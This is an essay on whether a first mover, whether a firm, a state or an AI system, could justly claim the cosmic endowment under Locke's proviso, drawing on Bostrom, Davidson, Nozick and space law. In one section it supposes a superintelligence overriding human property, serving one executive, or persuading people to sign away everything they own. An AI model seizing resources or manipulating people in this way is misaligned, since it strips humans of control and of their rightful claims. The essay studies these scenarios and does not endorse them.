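# The Lockean proviso and claims on the cosmic endowment

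## The cosmic endowment and how one actor could take it first

Nearly all the matter and energy that people could ever use lies beyond Earth, and nobody owns it. If a single company, state or AI system became able to take most of it before anyone else could, what would it owe the rest? The best-known test is the Lockean proviso, the English philosopher John Locke's condition that whoever takes unowned things must leave "enough and as good" for others. How much the test matters depends on how much there is to take and whether a single actor could take most of it first.

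### The size of the endowment

The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could in principle reach and use. It is finite because the expansion of the universe is speeding up. A probe leaving today at almost the speed of light could never reach anything more than roughly sixteen billion light years away. The endowment also shrinks even if nobody uses it, because each year of waiting puts a few more galaxies out of reach and the stars within reach keep burning their fuel.

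MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that the cosmic endowment contains about 10 billion reachable galaxies with around 100 billion stars each, or 10^21 stars in total. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimates in *Superintelligence* (2014) were lower: 6 × 10^18 stars for probes that travel at half the speed of light, and 2 × 10^20 at 99% of it. He then supposed that one star in ten has a habitable planet, that each such planet holds a billion people for a billion years, and that a life lasts a century. That gives about 10^35 human lives. If minds can run on computers, his conservative estimate was 10^58 lives.

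### What delay costs

Bostrom uses the term "astronomical waste" for the value lost while all this goes unused. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he counted only the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies around our own, and took it to hold about 10^13 stars. He borrowed an estimate that a computing structure around one star could run 10^42 operations per second, and he put the human brain at 10^17 operations per second or less. All the stars together could then run 10^55 operations per second, enough for 10^38 simulated people at a time. If each of them lives for about a century, every century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10^28 lives per second, which Bostrom rounds to 10^29.

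Bostrom's second figure counts only biological humans, for readers who doubt that a simulated person is a person. If an average star supports ten billion of them, the supercluster could hold 10^23, and each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. Both figures depend on assumptions about value: that the lives would be worth living, that welfare adds up across people, and that a good life counts for as much later as it does now. He argues that loosening the last two considerably would not change the result.

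Bostrom grants that the argument so far seems to favour haste, but he concludes that reducing existential risk matters far more. An existential risk is one that would destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently cripple its potential. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that anyone can influence last years or decades. By his estimate, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The figure can be reconstructed by assuming that the resources stay usable for at least a billion years, one per cent of which is 10 million.

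This exchange rate undercuts the argument that an actor should seize space quickly to avoid the losses from delay. Suppose that negotiating a division of space with other countries would take ten years. At Bostrom's rate, ten years are worth a millionth of a percentage point of existential risk, or one chance in a hundred million. If seizing space first raises the chance of a catastrophic war or a botched AI system by more than that, it is worse than negotiating. A first mover could answer that its seizure would lower the risk, perhaps by ending a dangerous race. That may be true, but it needs its own evidence, and the trillions of potential lives lost per second of delay do not support it. Astronomical waste also doesn't depend on who owns space, since many owners can fill a supercluster as well as one can.

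Bostrom allows one exception. On a "person-affecting" view, we have duties only to people who exist now or will exist anyway, and it is no loss if merely possible people never exist. Someone who holds this view has a reason to hurry if there is even a small chance that people alive today could survive long enough to enjoy the endowment, because those who die waiting get nothing. They have to weigh deaths from old age against the risk of a species-wide disaster. But the reason to hurry is that living people would benefit, so a seizure that shut most of them out would remove most of that reason.

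### From a lead in AI to a lead in space

First-mover capture means taking most long-run resources in a way that others cannot later undo. In the usual account, it would begin on Earth with a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom's 2014 book defines this as a lead in technology and other things "sufficient to enable" its holder "to achieve complete world domination". Military superiority is the obvious way to get such a lead. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines a less overt way, which is to grow faster than everyone else. Tom Davidson wrote the essay for Forethought, a research group that studies rapid AI progress.

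Today a richer economy cannot buy many more workers, because people take twenty years to grow up. Once machines can do both mental and physical work, an economy can use its output to buy more labour, which makes more output, and the growth rate itself rises. Davidson models this feedback loop with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is an economy's starting output and k is a constant. An economy's growth rate is then proportional to its size, so the larger of two economies gains a growing share of their joint output. Suppose two economies start at 60 and 40 and do not trade. When 90% of the time until the larger economy's modelled output becomes infinite has passed, it has 86% of their joint output. At 99%, it has 98%. No real economy can reach infinite output, but the gap becomes large well before physical limits need to constrain growth.

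Trade weakens the argument, since the countries left behind can trade with one another and grow as a bloc. The leader therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, but Davidson thinks it could still pass half. He notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and estimates that a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70%.

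The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that followers can steal or imitate what the leader had to invent, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. Most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials also lie outside any one country, so AI companies looking for customers would help to build the new machines abroad. He concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. One reader disagreed in the discussion under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong, arguing that leaks and espionage happen at ordinary human speed, so a country whose research runs a hundred times faster than normal gets further ahead between one leak and the next. That is a good reply if the copiers stay slow, but a rival with capable AI of its own might copy much faster.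 RAND, the American research institute, describes the same split between those who expect imitation to erode early leads in artificial general intelligence (AGI) and those who think a leader could entrench itself permanently.

Davidson considers a company less likely than a country to be the first mover, but still "strikingly plausible". The company would need a monopoly on the best AI, and it would then have to build up more physical capital than the rest of the world's roughly $400 trillion before a competitor caught up. If it started with $1 trillion and doubled that every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson guesses that the doubling time just after AGI would be about a year, which would give the company only $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later added that the fast case looks more plausible if AI systems have already rapidly improved their own software.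 The scenario also assumes that the government does not intervene.

The next step is to capture more of the Sun's output. Earth has a radius of 6,371 kilometres and is 150 million kilometres from the Sun, so it catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. (MacAskill and Moorhouse give "around two-billionths", which is about four times too high.) An actor that used a thousandth of the Sun's output would have about two million times as much power as all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Asteroids, moons and other planets contain the materials to build the collectors.

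MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with the growth of Russia, which used a lead in military technology to increase its land 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900. The comparison is imperfect, because people lived on the land that Russia took and nobody lives on the asteroids. But that difference brings out their most important point for the question of what a first mover owes. Whoever reaches off-world resources first could come to dominate everyone else without military action, and without making any other country or company worse off in absolute terms. For example, everyone else could keep all of Earth's sunlight while their share of the energy that civilisation uses fell to one part in two million.

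How unequal the result would be depends on how countries take the resources. If each took space resources in proportion to its economy, the ranking would not change, as Davidson observes, but it would become harder to reverse. If one country produced 90% of world output because it had better technology, others would normally catch up once technology reached its limits. They could not do so if that country had already taken 90% of the solar system. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of output could take more than 90% of the resources. Having industry in space first may help it, because later arrivals would still have to escape Earth's gravity.

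The first probes to other stars would not need to carry people. MacAskill and Moorhouse see no obvious reason why a "seed" for a new civilisation, meaning stored information plus machinery that can grow, should weigh much more than about 10 grams. At 99% of the speed of light, probes would reach the ten nearest star systems in around a decade and most reachable galaxies in 30 billion years. Because nothing travels faster than light, probes launched later would have almost no chance of overtaking them. If settled systems are also easy to defend, the first allocation of stars could last indefinitely. There is little evidence on defence. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a defender could surround its star with dust that would wreck anything arriving at close to the speed of light, and that distance gives attackers little reason to come, but they know of no standard treatment of the question.

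### Where the lead is won

One can think of this as three successive contests, for Earth, for the Sun and for the galaxy. The winner of one contest can shut other actors out of the next. The energy needed to launch probes shows how strongly the contest for the Sun affects the contest for the galaxy. Accelerating a one-kilogram probe to 99% of the speed of light takes at least 5.5 × 10^17 joules, so ten billion of them, one for every reachable galaxy, take 5.5 × 10^27. The Sun gives off that much in about 14 seconds. An actor with a thousandth of the Sun's output could gather it in four hours, while an actor that captured all the sunlight falling on Earth would need a thousand years.

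People who think the contest for the Sun is decisive emphasize compounding growth. Solar collectors power the mining of material for more collectors, until they form a Dyson swarm, a cloud of collectors orbiting the Sun. If the number of collectors doubles every year, a four-year head start gives a 16-fold lead. If it doubles every month, a one-year head start gives a lead of about 4,000-fold. On this view, even a country or company that trails on Earth might win by putting its effort into space while the leader concentrates on growth on Earth.

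The opposing view is that growth on Earth may decide which actor dominates before anyone leaves for space. Machines that can copy themselves on an asteroid can presumably do so in a desert, and output on Earth could grow by many orders of magnitude. Everybody with such machines would already be racing, so nobody would give a rival a year's head start. Davidson similarly argues that, unless taking space is itself winner-takes-all, it lets a country lock in dominance it already has rather than gain dominance it lacks.

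The second view looks stronger on who wins. To start early in space, a trailing actor would need launches and factories on a scale that rivals could hardly miss. But space still determines whether the win can be reversed, and this affects when rules are needed. If the lead comes from AI on Earth, nobody will be able to enforce a rule about asteroids that governments agree on after the leader has pulled ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want international agreements well in advance. They argue that other countries would be more likely to step in while they still could if exclusive grabs clearly broke international law. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids national appropriation, though lawyers disagree about how far the ban reaches.

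### Launch capacity in 2026

For now, rockets are the only way into space, and one company has most of the launch capacity. According to Kadoa's *SpaceX has launched more mass than the rest of the world combined* (2026), SpaceX carried 2,330 tonnes to orbit in 2025, or 81% of the world's total, while everyone else carried 537 tonnes. It carried another 1,683 tonnes from January to 14 November 2026, a slightly slower pace. Wall's *Launch monster* (2026) reported in June that SpaceX has also launched more satellites than the rest of humanity combined.

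SpaceX also develops AI and is now joining the two businesses. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authorised it to put up to one million satellites into orbit as data centres, under the name Starmind. According to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026), the company must begin deployment by November 2033 and reach a tenth of the total by 2035 and half by November 2038. It has about 11,000 satellites in orbit today. *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) reports that the Secure World Foundation and the American Astronomical Society worry about collisions, effects on astronomy, and what re-entering satellites do to the atmosphere. A few days later Nvidia unveiled a computing platform for the Starmind satellites (Wall, *The heart of Starmind*, 2026).

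The economics depend on Starship, the company's largest rocket. In Forethought's *Will we put data centers in space*, the physicist Avi Parrack and Davidson explain that orbit offers cheap and nearly constant solar power, but using it only pays if launch costs fall to around $100 per kilogram or less. The plan is also tiny compared with the endowment. Even if each of the million satellites gathered a full megawatt, which is generous, together they would collect about six millionths of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

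They matter more for who controls access to space. In November, Parrack and Davidson discussed why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of global launch capacity once Starship is flying, in *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance*, a podcast from Forethought (2026). If everyone else kept lifting 537 tonnes a year, a 99% share would require lifting about 53,000 tonnes a year, about 23 times what SpaceX lifted in 2025.

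They also ask whether the United States could then "pull up the ladder" and keep rivals out of space, for instance with the orbiting interceptors it plans for its Golden Dome missile defence. Rivals could fight back, for example by jamming, hacking, using ground-based lasers or striking launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but not use it. Deliberate clouds of debris seem a less promising way to block launches. *Could space debris block access to outer space* concludes that debris matters much less than its author first thought it might, but adds that better methods without debris could exist.

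SpaceX is already the front runner on the first few steps of the route, and its advantage is large by any ordinary commercial standard. This does not amount to first-mover capture, because SpaceX operates under licences from a government that could stop it, and leading in rockets is not the same as leading in AI.

### Would anyone's claim survive?

Some people in the AI world expect their shares in AI companies to become something like titles to galaxies. Critics find this absurd, and their objection applies to any human claim on the cosmic endowment. They argue that property depends ultimately on somebody's power to enforce it, and a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would have more power than any court or state. Owning gold did not protect the Aztecs from the Spanish, who had better weapons. An executive whose AI obeyed only him would be unlikely to resign just because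 the board had the legal authority to remove him. Several superintelligences might respect one another's holdings to avoid destructive fights, but humans would not be included in that arrangement. Even an AI that honoured contracts to the letter could persuade people to sign away everything they owned.

One reply is that existing institutions may survive the transition. If developers succeed in making AI follow published rules drawn up under existing law, the people with influence during the transition will mostly be property owners, who have little reason to abolish property. Anyone seizing sole control would also have to get past colleagues, rival firms and the government. A second reply assumes the worse case, that a small group does gain control. Its members will want different things, so the natural settlement is to divide the universe into regions, let each member decide what happens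 in one, ban a few things such as torture everywhere, and build AI systems to enforce the agreement. Each member would in effect own a region. This is not a reason to buy shares, however, because the group would have no obvious motive to divide the stars in proportion to shareholdings.

A third reply is that respect for possession is older than law. In the biologist John Maynard Smith's hawk–dove game, two animals meet over a prize worth V, and the loser of a fight suffers harm C. One strategy is to fight if you were there first and otherwise give way. When all the others play this strategy, an animal that also plays it gains V/2 on average, while one that always fights gains 3V/4 − C/4, which is less whenever C is greater than V. The convention then holds without police, and wolves and dogs keep territories in much this way.

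But this holds only if the harm from a fight (C) exceeds the value of the prize (V). That may well be true between two superintelligences of similar strength. Between a superintelligence and people who cannot hurt it, C is close to zero and V is a galaxy, so the stronger side has no reason in this game to hold back. Human claims would then last only if the AI's makers had built it to respect them. In that case, the decision that matters is whose claims the system will honour. Somebody makes that decision before any probe leaves, and a duty to leave enough and as good for others would have to bind whoever makes it.

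## What the Lockean proviso requires, and whether a first mover could meet it

Locke stated this duty in *Chapter 5. Of Property*, part of his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689). He wanted to explain how one person could come to own part of a world that God had given to everyone in common, without first getting everyone's consent, since people would have starved waiting for it. He started from the claim that each person owns himself, and so owns his labour. Someone who gathers acorns under an oak mixes his labour with them, and nobody else can then take the acorns without taking the labour too. They are his, "at least where there is enough, and as good, left in common for others".

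Locke added a limit on waste. A person may take as much as he can use before it spoils, and anything beyond that belongs to others. The same rule applies to land. A man owns the land he tills if he can use what it produces, but if the grass rots inside his fence, anyone else may take the plot. Locke expected neither limit to cause much trouble, since one man's labour could never "subdue or appropriate all". He compared taking a field to drinking from a river, which leaves plenty for others. Gold and silver don't rot, however, so a person could pile them up without wasting anything. Locke thought that by agreeing to value these metals, people had consented to very unequal holdings.

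### Nozick's weaker version

The American philosopher Robert Nozick revived the argument three centuries later in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He points out that when someone appropriates an object, other people can lose both the chance to appropriate it themselves and the freedom to use it without owning it.

If the lost chance to appropriate counts, the proviso seems to rule out all property in anything finite. Suppose Z is the first person to find nothing good left to take. Y, the previous taker, broke the rule by leaving Z without enough. But then X, who came before Y, left Y with nothing he could rightfully take, so X broke the rule as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier taker, back to A, who took the first piece when there was plenty. Applied to the cosmic endowment, it would forbid the first claim to an asteroid as well as the last claim to a galaxy. Some philosophers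 accept a conclusion of this kind. *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else*, for example, argues that nobody has ever appropriated a natural resource.

Nozick blocks the regress by counting only the lost freedom to use things. Z can no longer appropriate anything, but he may still have things to use, and he may gain more from living in an economy with private property than he has lost. On this weaker proviso, a taking is permissible if it makes nobody worse off than they would be if the thing had stayed unowned. A taker who would otherwise fail this test can pass by compensating those left worse off.

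The weaker version still restricts owners. Someone who takes the only water hole in a desert may not charge what he likes. The same is true of someone whose water hole becomes the only one because the others have dried up, even though he did nothing wrong. But a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals may set his own terms for selling it, because others can still get the same chemicals.

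Whether a taking satisfies the proviso then depends on the baseline, the situation against which we compare people's position after the taking. Nozick admits that the baseline needs more work than he gives it. But he thinks it is so low, compared with what a society with private property produces, that violations would arise only in catastrophes or on desert islands.

### Cohen's objection and equal shares

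Cohen (1985), in *Nozick on Appropriation*, says libertarians hold that people can rightfully own "potentially indefinitely unequal amounts" of the world's resources. He objects that the proviso's baseline is arbitrary. According to Otsuka's (2006) account of this objection in *How to be a Libertarian without being Inegalitarian*, the proviso lets a "first grabber" monopolise every chance of improvement so long as everyone else lives no worse than hunter-gatherers on unowned land. But people could also have divided the land, or someone else could have reached it first. A person who does slightly better than a hunter-gatherer may do far worse than they would have in either case, and Nozick gives no good reason to ignore those alternatives. Gildea, in *The Proper Meaning of Private Property*, adds that Nozick's view cannot rule out one person justly owning the whole world.

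The equal-share reading raises the baseline. Otsuka lets people take unowned resources only if everyone else can acquire an equally advantageous share, and he calls shares equal when they give people the same opportunity for welfare. A disabled person might therefore need more land than a healthy one. An earlier version by the philosopher Hillel Steiner requires only that nobody prefers someone else's bundle of resources to their own. According to Gildea, the common reason for such views is that nobody made the world's resources, so nobody begins with a better claim to them.

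### Are space resources unowned?

A first mover that wanted to justify taking most of the cosmic endowment would need three premises:

1. Space resources are unowned, so it needs nobody's permission.
2. Launching probes or AI systems is labour that earns title to what they reach.
3. The taking leaves enough for others, or at least makes nobody worse off.

The word "common" can describe two kinds of property, and the difference matters for the claim that space is unowned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) distinguishes common property, which everyone may use, from collective property, whose use the community decides together. Locke needed a similar distinction because he held that anyone could take acorns from the original commons, but nobody could fence off an English village common without the consent of the other commoners, since they held it by agreement.

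No one has worked on distant galaxies or agreed to share them as villagers share a pasture. People who say that humanity collectively owns them therefore need to explain how that ownership arose, as Nozick demands of those who believe in collective ownership of land. Whether treaties provide such an agreement is a question for space law. Leaving law aside, it is reasonable to assume that uninhabited galaxies are unowned. This assumption helps the first mover less than it may seem to, because the equal-share reading of the proviso also starts from unowned resources.

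### Does launching a probe earn a galaxy?

The premise about labour is much weaker. Nozick asked whether an astronaut who clears a plot on Mars would own the plot, the planet or the universe. Someone who builds a fence has presumably worked only on the fence and the ground beneath it, not on the field inside. Someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea loses the juice and does not come to own the sea. Sending a ten-gram probe to a galaxy of 100 billion stars seems much like pouring the juice into the sea. At most, the probe's owner has earned the asteroid it mines and the starlight it collects.

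A first mover could reply that its probes will build more probes until they have worked on every star. Locke allowed people to own the results of work they did not do with their own hands, such as "the turfs my servant has cut", so using machines is no obstacle. But his confidence that labour would keep holdings modest rested on how little one man can do. Self-copying machines remove that limit, so only the rules about waste and about what remains for others would still restrict how much a first mover could claim.

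Locke's rule against waste would still limit some of the first mover's claims. Locke held that if the grass on enclosed land rotted unused, someone else could take the land. By the same rule, someone else could take a star that the first mover claimed but did not use, because its light would be going to waste. Matter that keeps for billions of years is more like gold, and Locke set no limit on hoarding gold.

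A defender of Locke must also explain why labour should earn the whole object and not just the value it adds. Locke's answer for farmland was that labour accounted for nine-tenths of the value of useful products, and in most cases ninety-nine hundredths, so giving the farmer the land itself gave him little extra. In a mature space economy, these proportions could well reverse. If machines make labour almost free and every owner has the same technology, the scarce resources are raw matter and energy, which nobody made.

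The labour is also not entirely the first mover's own. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that AI grows out of a "global tree of knowledge", which includes the discoveries of earlier generations and the schools, public research, infrastructure and workers that support discovery now. They conclude that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. Nozick argued that people who passively receive a public good do not owe payment for it, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI developers are not passive, since they use public knowledge on an industrial scale to make commercial products.

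That reply works against a developer who claims to owe nothing, but it is less clear that it shows a debt to everyone on Earth. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh consider farmers, fishers and people on remote islands, and argue that sharing the benefits with everyone is the best practical way to repay them, since nobody can trace each contribution. A developer could answer that it has already paid many contributors through wages, prices and taxes. In any case, the argument supports a claim to benefits, not part-ownership of the galaxies. Locke remarked that a loaf of bread depends on the people who broke the oxen and dug the iron for the plough, but he didn't conclude that each of them owned part of the loaf.

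#### Could an AI system own what it takes?

If a firm owns the AI system, Locke's remark about the servant suggests that the firm gets whatever title the system earns. An AI system acting for itself is a harder case. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), Fagan notes that the law requires natural persons at the top of every chain of ownership, though legislators could change that. When nobody can trace an AI system's owner, he would often give ownership to the first person who gains control of it. In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), Goldstein and Salib would instead give AI systems with goals of their own legal rights and duties, so that they have a reason to behave well.

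In Locke's theory, a labourer owns the product of his labour only because he first owns the labour, so the moral question is whether an AI system owns itself. Nobody has settled this. But an AI system that owned things would have to meet the proviso like any other owner, and if AI systems can be owners, they presumably also count among the "others" for whom an owner must leave enough. With a thousand AI systems for every living person, an equal share of the reachable galaxies would fall from 125 billion stars to about 125 million.

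### Enough for people not yet born

Equal shares of the endowment are difficult to define because most of the people who could ever use it do not exist yet. Gildea, following Otsuka, argues that dividing the world among everyone who will ever live would leave each person an infinitely small share, because nobody can put a limit on future population. Dividing it among people alive now would let them use up everything.

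The first difficulty may be less serious in practice, because the endowment is finite and can support only a finite number of lives. Bostrom roughly estimates 2 × 10^20 reachable stars and 10^35 human lives. If each star has the mass of the Sun, an equal share is about 4 trillion tonnes of matter per person, which is plenty. With his estimate of 10^58 simulated lives, it is about 40 micrograms. Whether equal division is generous or absurd therefore depends on which future beings will exist, and the first mover would strongly influence that.

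Gildea reports that Otsuka's own solution is a "lifetime leasehold", under which people may use their share while they live but may not bequeath it or entirely destroy it. This suits farmland better than stars, because a leaseholder who burns a star's hydrogen cannot return it. A company or an AI system could also exist indefinitely, so its lease might never end unless the rules set a fixed term.

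Nozick's version requires less, since later generations need only be no worse off than if the resources had stayed unowned. If nobody owned the galaxies, people born in a thousand years could use them with the technology of their day. A permanent title would remove that freedom, so the owner would still owe them compensation for whatever they lost.

### One firm and ten billion galaxies

Suppose a firm claims all of the roughly 10 billion reachable galaxies while the incomes of 8 billion people rise tenfold. An equal share would have been 1.25 galaxies per person.

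The firm fails Locke's test because it leaves nothing comparable for anyone else. It might argue that nobody else can use a galaxy today, and that Locke says someone who leaves others all they can use "does as good as take nothing". But the claim is permanent, and other people could soon have similar probes.

It also fails the equal-share test. If it had 10,000 shareholders, their equal shares would total 12,500 galaxies, or one in every 800,000. The tenfold incomes could make up for everyone else's missing shares only if they were as valuable, which they plainly are not if we count stars. The gap might be narrower on Otsuka's measure, because extra galaxies may add very little to the welfare of someone with a long and comfortable life. But people who wanted to found new societies would still have lost nearly all their chance to do so.

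Whether the firm meets Nozick's proviso depends on what caused the tenfold rise in incomes. The AI is like the drug in one of Nozick's examples, which its inventor made and may sell on his own terms, while the galaxies are more like the water hole in another, which nobody made. So if AI would have raised incomes just as much with the galaxies still unowned, none of the gain counts in favour of taking them.

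However, if the baseline is the use people make of other galaxies now, the firm meets the proviso without paying any compensation. People only look at other galaxies, so the firm has taken almost nothing from them. If the baseline includes what people would later have gained from open access, the result can be very different. Suppose the firm makes everyone ten times richer, but open access would eventually have made them a hundred times richer. The firm has then left them with a tenth of what they would have had.

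One of Nozick's cases favours the second baseline. Someone finds a useful substance in an out-of-the-way place and takes all of it. At first this deprives nobody, since nobody else would have found it. But over time it becomes more likely that others would have found it, so Nozick suggests that the finder's rights might weaken, for example through limits on bequest. Other people already know where the galaxies are, so if rivals are a few years behind in AI, even his weak proviso would support only a short period of exclusive control, unless the firm compensated everyone else.

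The firm's best reply is that it would not have developed the AI without the prospect of owning galaxies. In that case, some of the tenfold rise comes from the system of appropriation, and Nozick allows such benefits to count. But companies were already building AI for profits on Earth, so the firm would have to show how much sooner or better the technology arrived because of that prospect.

Even if the firm's title met the proviso at first, the proviso could later limit it. In about five billion years the Sun will exhaust the hydrogen in its core. If anyone still depended on the Sun then, the firm would own every alternative, and the proviso would no longer let it charge whatever it liked.

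Whether a firm could meet the proviso depends heavily on how much it claims. A firm that took a thousand galaxies would leave 9,999,999,000 for others, and if they could reach these, it would have a reasonable case on every reading of the proviso except the strictest. A firm that claimed the whole endowment would have a case only if the baseline ignored what other people would soon be able to do.

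### Clear titles, trade and the cost of racing

A first mover could also defend its title on economic grounds. Goldstein and Salib argue that the initial distribution of resources need not be permanent, because trade moves them to whoever values them most. Rockefeller and Carnegie gained enormous early leads in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Collective control weakens the incentive to put resources to good use, and very small holdings are expensive to combine for a large project. Goldstein and Salib therefore prefer clear, individual titles, even when these go to whoever arrives first.

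This is a good argument for having owners, but it gives little support for a single owner of everything. Goldstein and Salib recommend "medium-sized bundles" of rights and expect democracies to break up firms that become too powerful, as the United States broke up Standard Oil. A firm with most of the Sun's output might be stronger than any government that tried to break it up. High oil prices also encouraged people to look for substitutes, but nothing can substitute for matter and energy in general.

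Efficient trade does not settle who deserves the proceeds. If bargaining became almost free, the same galaxies might end up in the same uses whether one firm or 8 billion people owned them at the start, but the initial ownership would determine who got paid. Goldstein and Salib accept that in such a world the main question is who starts with what, which is the question the proviso is meant to answer.

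First possession also encourages people to race. Fagan values the rule because it is simple and brings resources into use quickly, but if two people gallop towards the same piece of land, the loser's effort is wasted. Suppose two equally fast firms compete for a prize worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning and can justify spending up to 50, so together they may spend as much as the prize is worth. Fagan notes that the waste is smaller when everyone knows who is faster, because the slower party gives up. That would reduce the waste if one AI developer were far ahead, but not during the close race that came before. Developers might also skip safety precautions to keep up, which would add to the waste.

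The race could continue in space. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled colonists who compete to settle new star systems. The fastest come to dominate the frontier, even if they burn resources that slower settlers would have put to better use. Secure titles would reduce this waste if people agreed on them before the race. A rule that grants title only on arrival would intensify the race.

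MacAskill and Moorhouse raised another objection to the hope that trade will correct a bad start. Suppose that two owners each want as many resources as possible, value the billionth galaxy as much as the first, and don't mind when they get it. Neither can gain a galaxy unless the other loses one, so they have nothing to trade and the first division is final. Goldstein and Salib answer that the total is not fixed. One civilisation might specialise in propulsion and another in turning matter into computers, and both would gain by exchanging what they learn. Faster probes would reach galaxies that would otherwise be lost to delay, and better technology would get more out of every galaxy they already own.

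An owner of 10 billion galaxies who wanted only to maximize output would gain by trading away up to 99 million of them for an invention that made each of the others 1% more productive. But somebody else would have to come up with the invention first. If the owner's AI systems could do all the research, and the owner could always make more of these systems, the other 8 billion people might have nothing to offer that was worth even one galaxy.

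## What space law says about taking resources

Governments agreed on a rule for unowned space in 1967, long before anyone could take much of it. The rule is in the *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, usually called the Outer Space Treaty, which has more than 110 parties, including the United States, Russia and China. The treaty covers "outer space, including the moon and other celestial bodies" and sets no outer limit, so it applies to distant galaxies as well as the Moon.

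Under Article I of the Outer Space Treaty, states must explore and use space "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries". Every state is free to use it, with "free access to all areas of celestial bodies". Under the non-appropriation principle in Article II, outer space is "not subject to national appropriation" by claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by "any other means". Under Article VI, states bear international responsibility for their "national activities in outer space", including those of private companies, which they must authorise and continuously supervise.

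The treaty does not define appropriation. In *Space Mining*, Byers and Boley (2023) applied the standard steps for interpreting a treaty, from the ordinary meaning of its words to the negotiating record. They point out that "national appropriation" has no ordinary meaning, because nobody uses the phrase anywhere else. It could mean title to territory, or just one state's exclusive use of something. They conclude that the treaty leaves open whether miners can own what they dig up.

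### Fish or seabed minerals?

Most space lawyers reject private ownership of land in space, for two reasons. First, a title is worth little unless some government enforces it against other people. A government that enforced titles to lunar land would be deciding who may use the Moon, which looks like the appropriation by "other means" that Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bans. Second, Article VI obliges governments to keep their companies' activities in line with the treaty. On the narrowest reading, Article II binds only states, so a company could own an asteroid even though the United States could not. The argument for this reading is that the drafters banned only "national" appropriation in Article II, although they mentioned private actors in Article VI and could have done so in Article II too.

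The United States favours the reading that nobody may own the ground, but a miner may own what comes out of it. The usual analogy is fishing. No state can own the high seas, but a crew owns the tuna it catches there. Article I of the Outer Space Treaty guarantees free use, and the freedom to use the Moon would be worth little to a miner who could not keep the ice. Byers and Boley consider this view "at least tenable".

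Other governments think Article II bars ownership of the material too. The ban covers appropriation "by means of use", which could easily describe mining. And if a miner may own every tonne it removes, the ban protects only what the miner leaves behind. The analogy is the deep seabed, where the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) makes minerals the "common heritage of mankind". A company needs a contract from an international authority to mine them, and the authority must share the benefits fairly. In 2021 Indonesia told the UN space committee that common heritage and non-appropriation both apply to space resources. In 2020 the head of Russia's space agency called attempts to privatise the Moon illegal.

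The wording of Article II favours the fishing analogy, since it does not mention resources, while the seabed convention expressly bans claims to them. But mining in space is more like the seabed case. Fish breed, so a modest catch leaves as many for the next crew, whereas ice in a lunar crater does not grow back, and a mine can keep everyone else off the site for years. The American reading is reasonable for a firm that takes a little, but it sets no limit on quantity, so it contains nothing like "enough and as good" to constrain a firm that wants everything.

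### How governments are filling the gap

A 2015 American law lets citizens own and sell resources they recover from asteroids or elsewhere in space. Congress added that the United States was not claiming sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg passed its own law in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021. *Space Resources in the Evolutionary Course of Space Lawmaking* argues that the American act matters less for its content than as a sign of change in how space law is made and who makes it.

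What states do after signing a treaty can also affect its meaning, if their practice shows that the parties agree on how to interpret it. In 2020 NASA signed contracts to buy small amounts of lunar soil from four companies once they had collected it. Byers and Boley explain that the stated purpose was to create this kind of practice.

The Artemis Accords, principles for exploring the Moon that the United States launched in 2020, support the same view. Signatories affirm that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". Space Daily's *The treaty that governs the Moon was written in 1967* (2026) counted 70 signatories in August. The Accords are not binding and do not amend the treaty. Because China and Russia have not signed, the Accords do not show that the treaty's parties as a whole agree.

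The common-heritage approach has attracted far less support. The Moon Agreement of 1979 applies it to the Moon and the other bodies of the solar system. Under the agreement, nobody may own resources "in place", and the parties must set up an international regime to share the benefits equitably once mining is about to become feasible. Fewer than 20 states belong, and none of them is the United States, Russia or China. In *Property rights and the duty to extend human life* (2011), the philosopher Tony Milligan doubts that humanity literally owns the Moon and remarks that we could hardly defend our title against another intelligent species, if one existed. The claim of shared ownership is really a way to stop some humans from taking the Moon for themselves.

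Since 2021 a working group of the UN space committee has been seeking agreement on space resources. Ünüvar's *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (2026) reports that the group published a consolidated draft of recommended principles alongside its meeting on 24 September 2026, the first of six planned before the committee's legal session in April 2027. According to UNOOSA's *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, the group should finish the principles in 2027, and the General Assembly might then adopt them. They would not be legally binding.

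Article II has been one of the points of disagreement. In July 2025, *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (Freeland and Ahmed, 2025) included a clause on extraction that closely follows the Artemis Accords, but listed it among the provisions on which delegations had no common understanding. In October, Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) also described the clause as lacking a common understanding.

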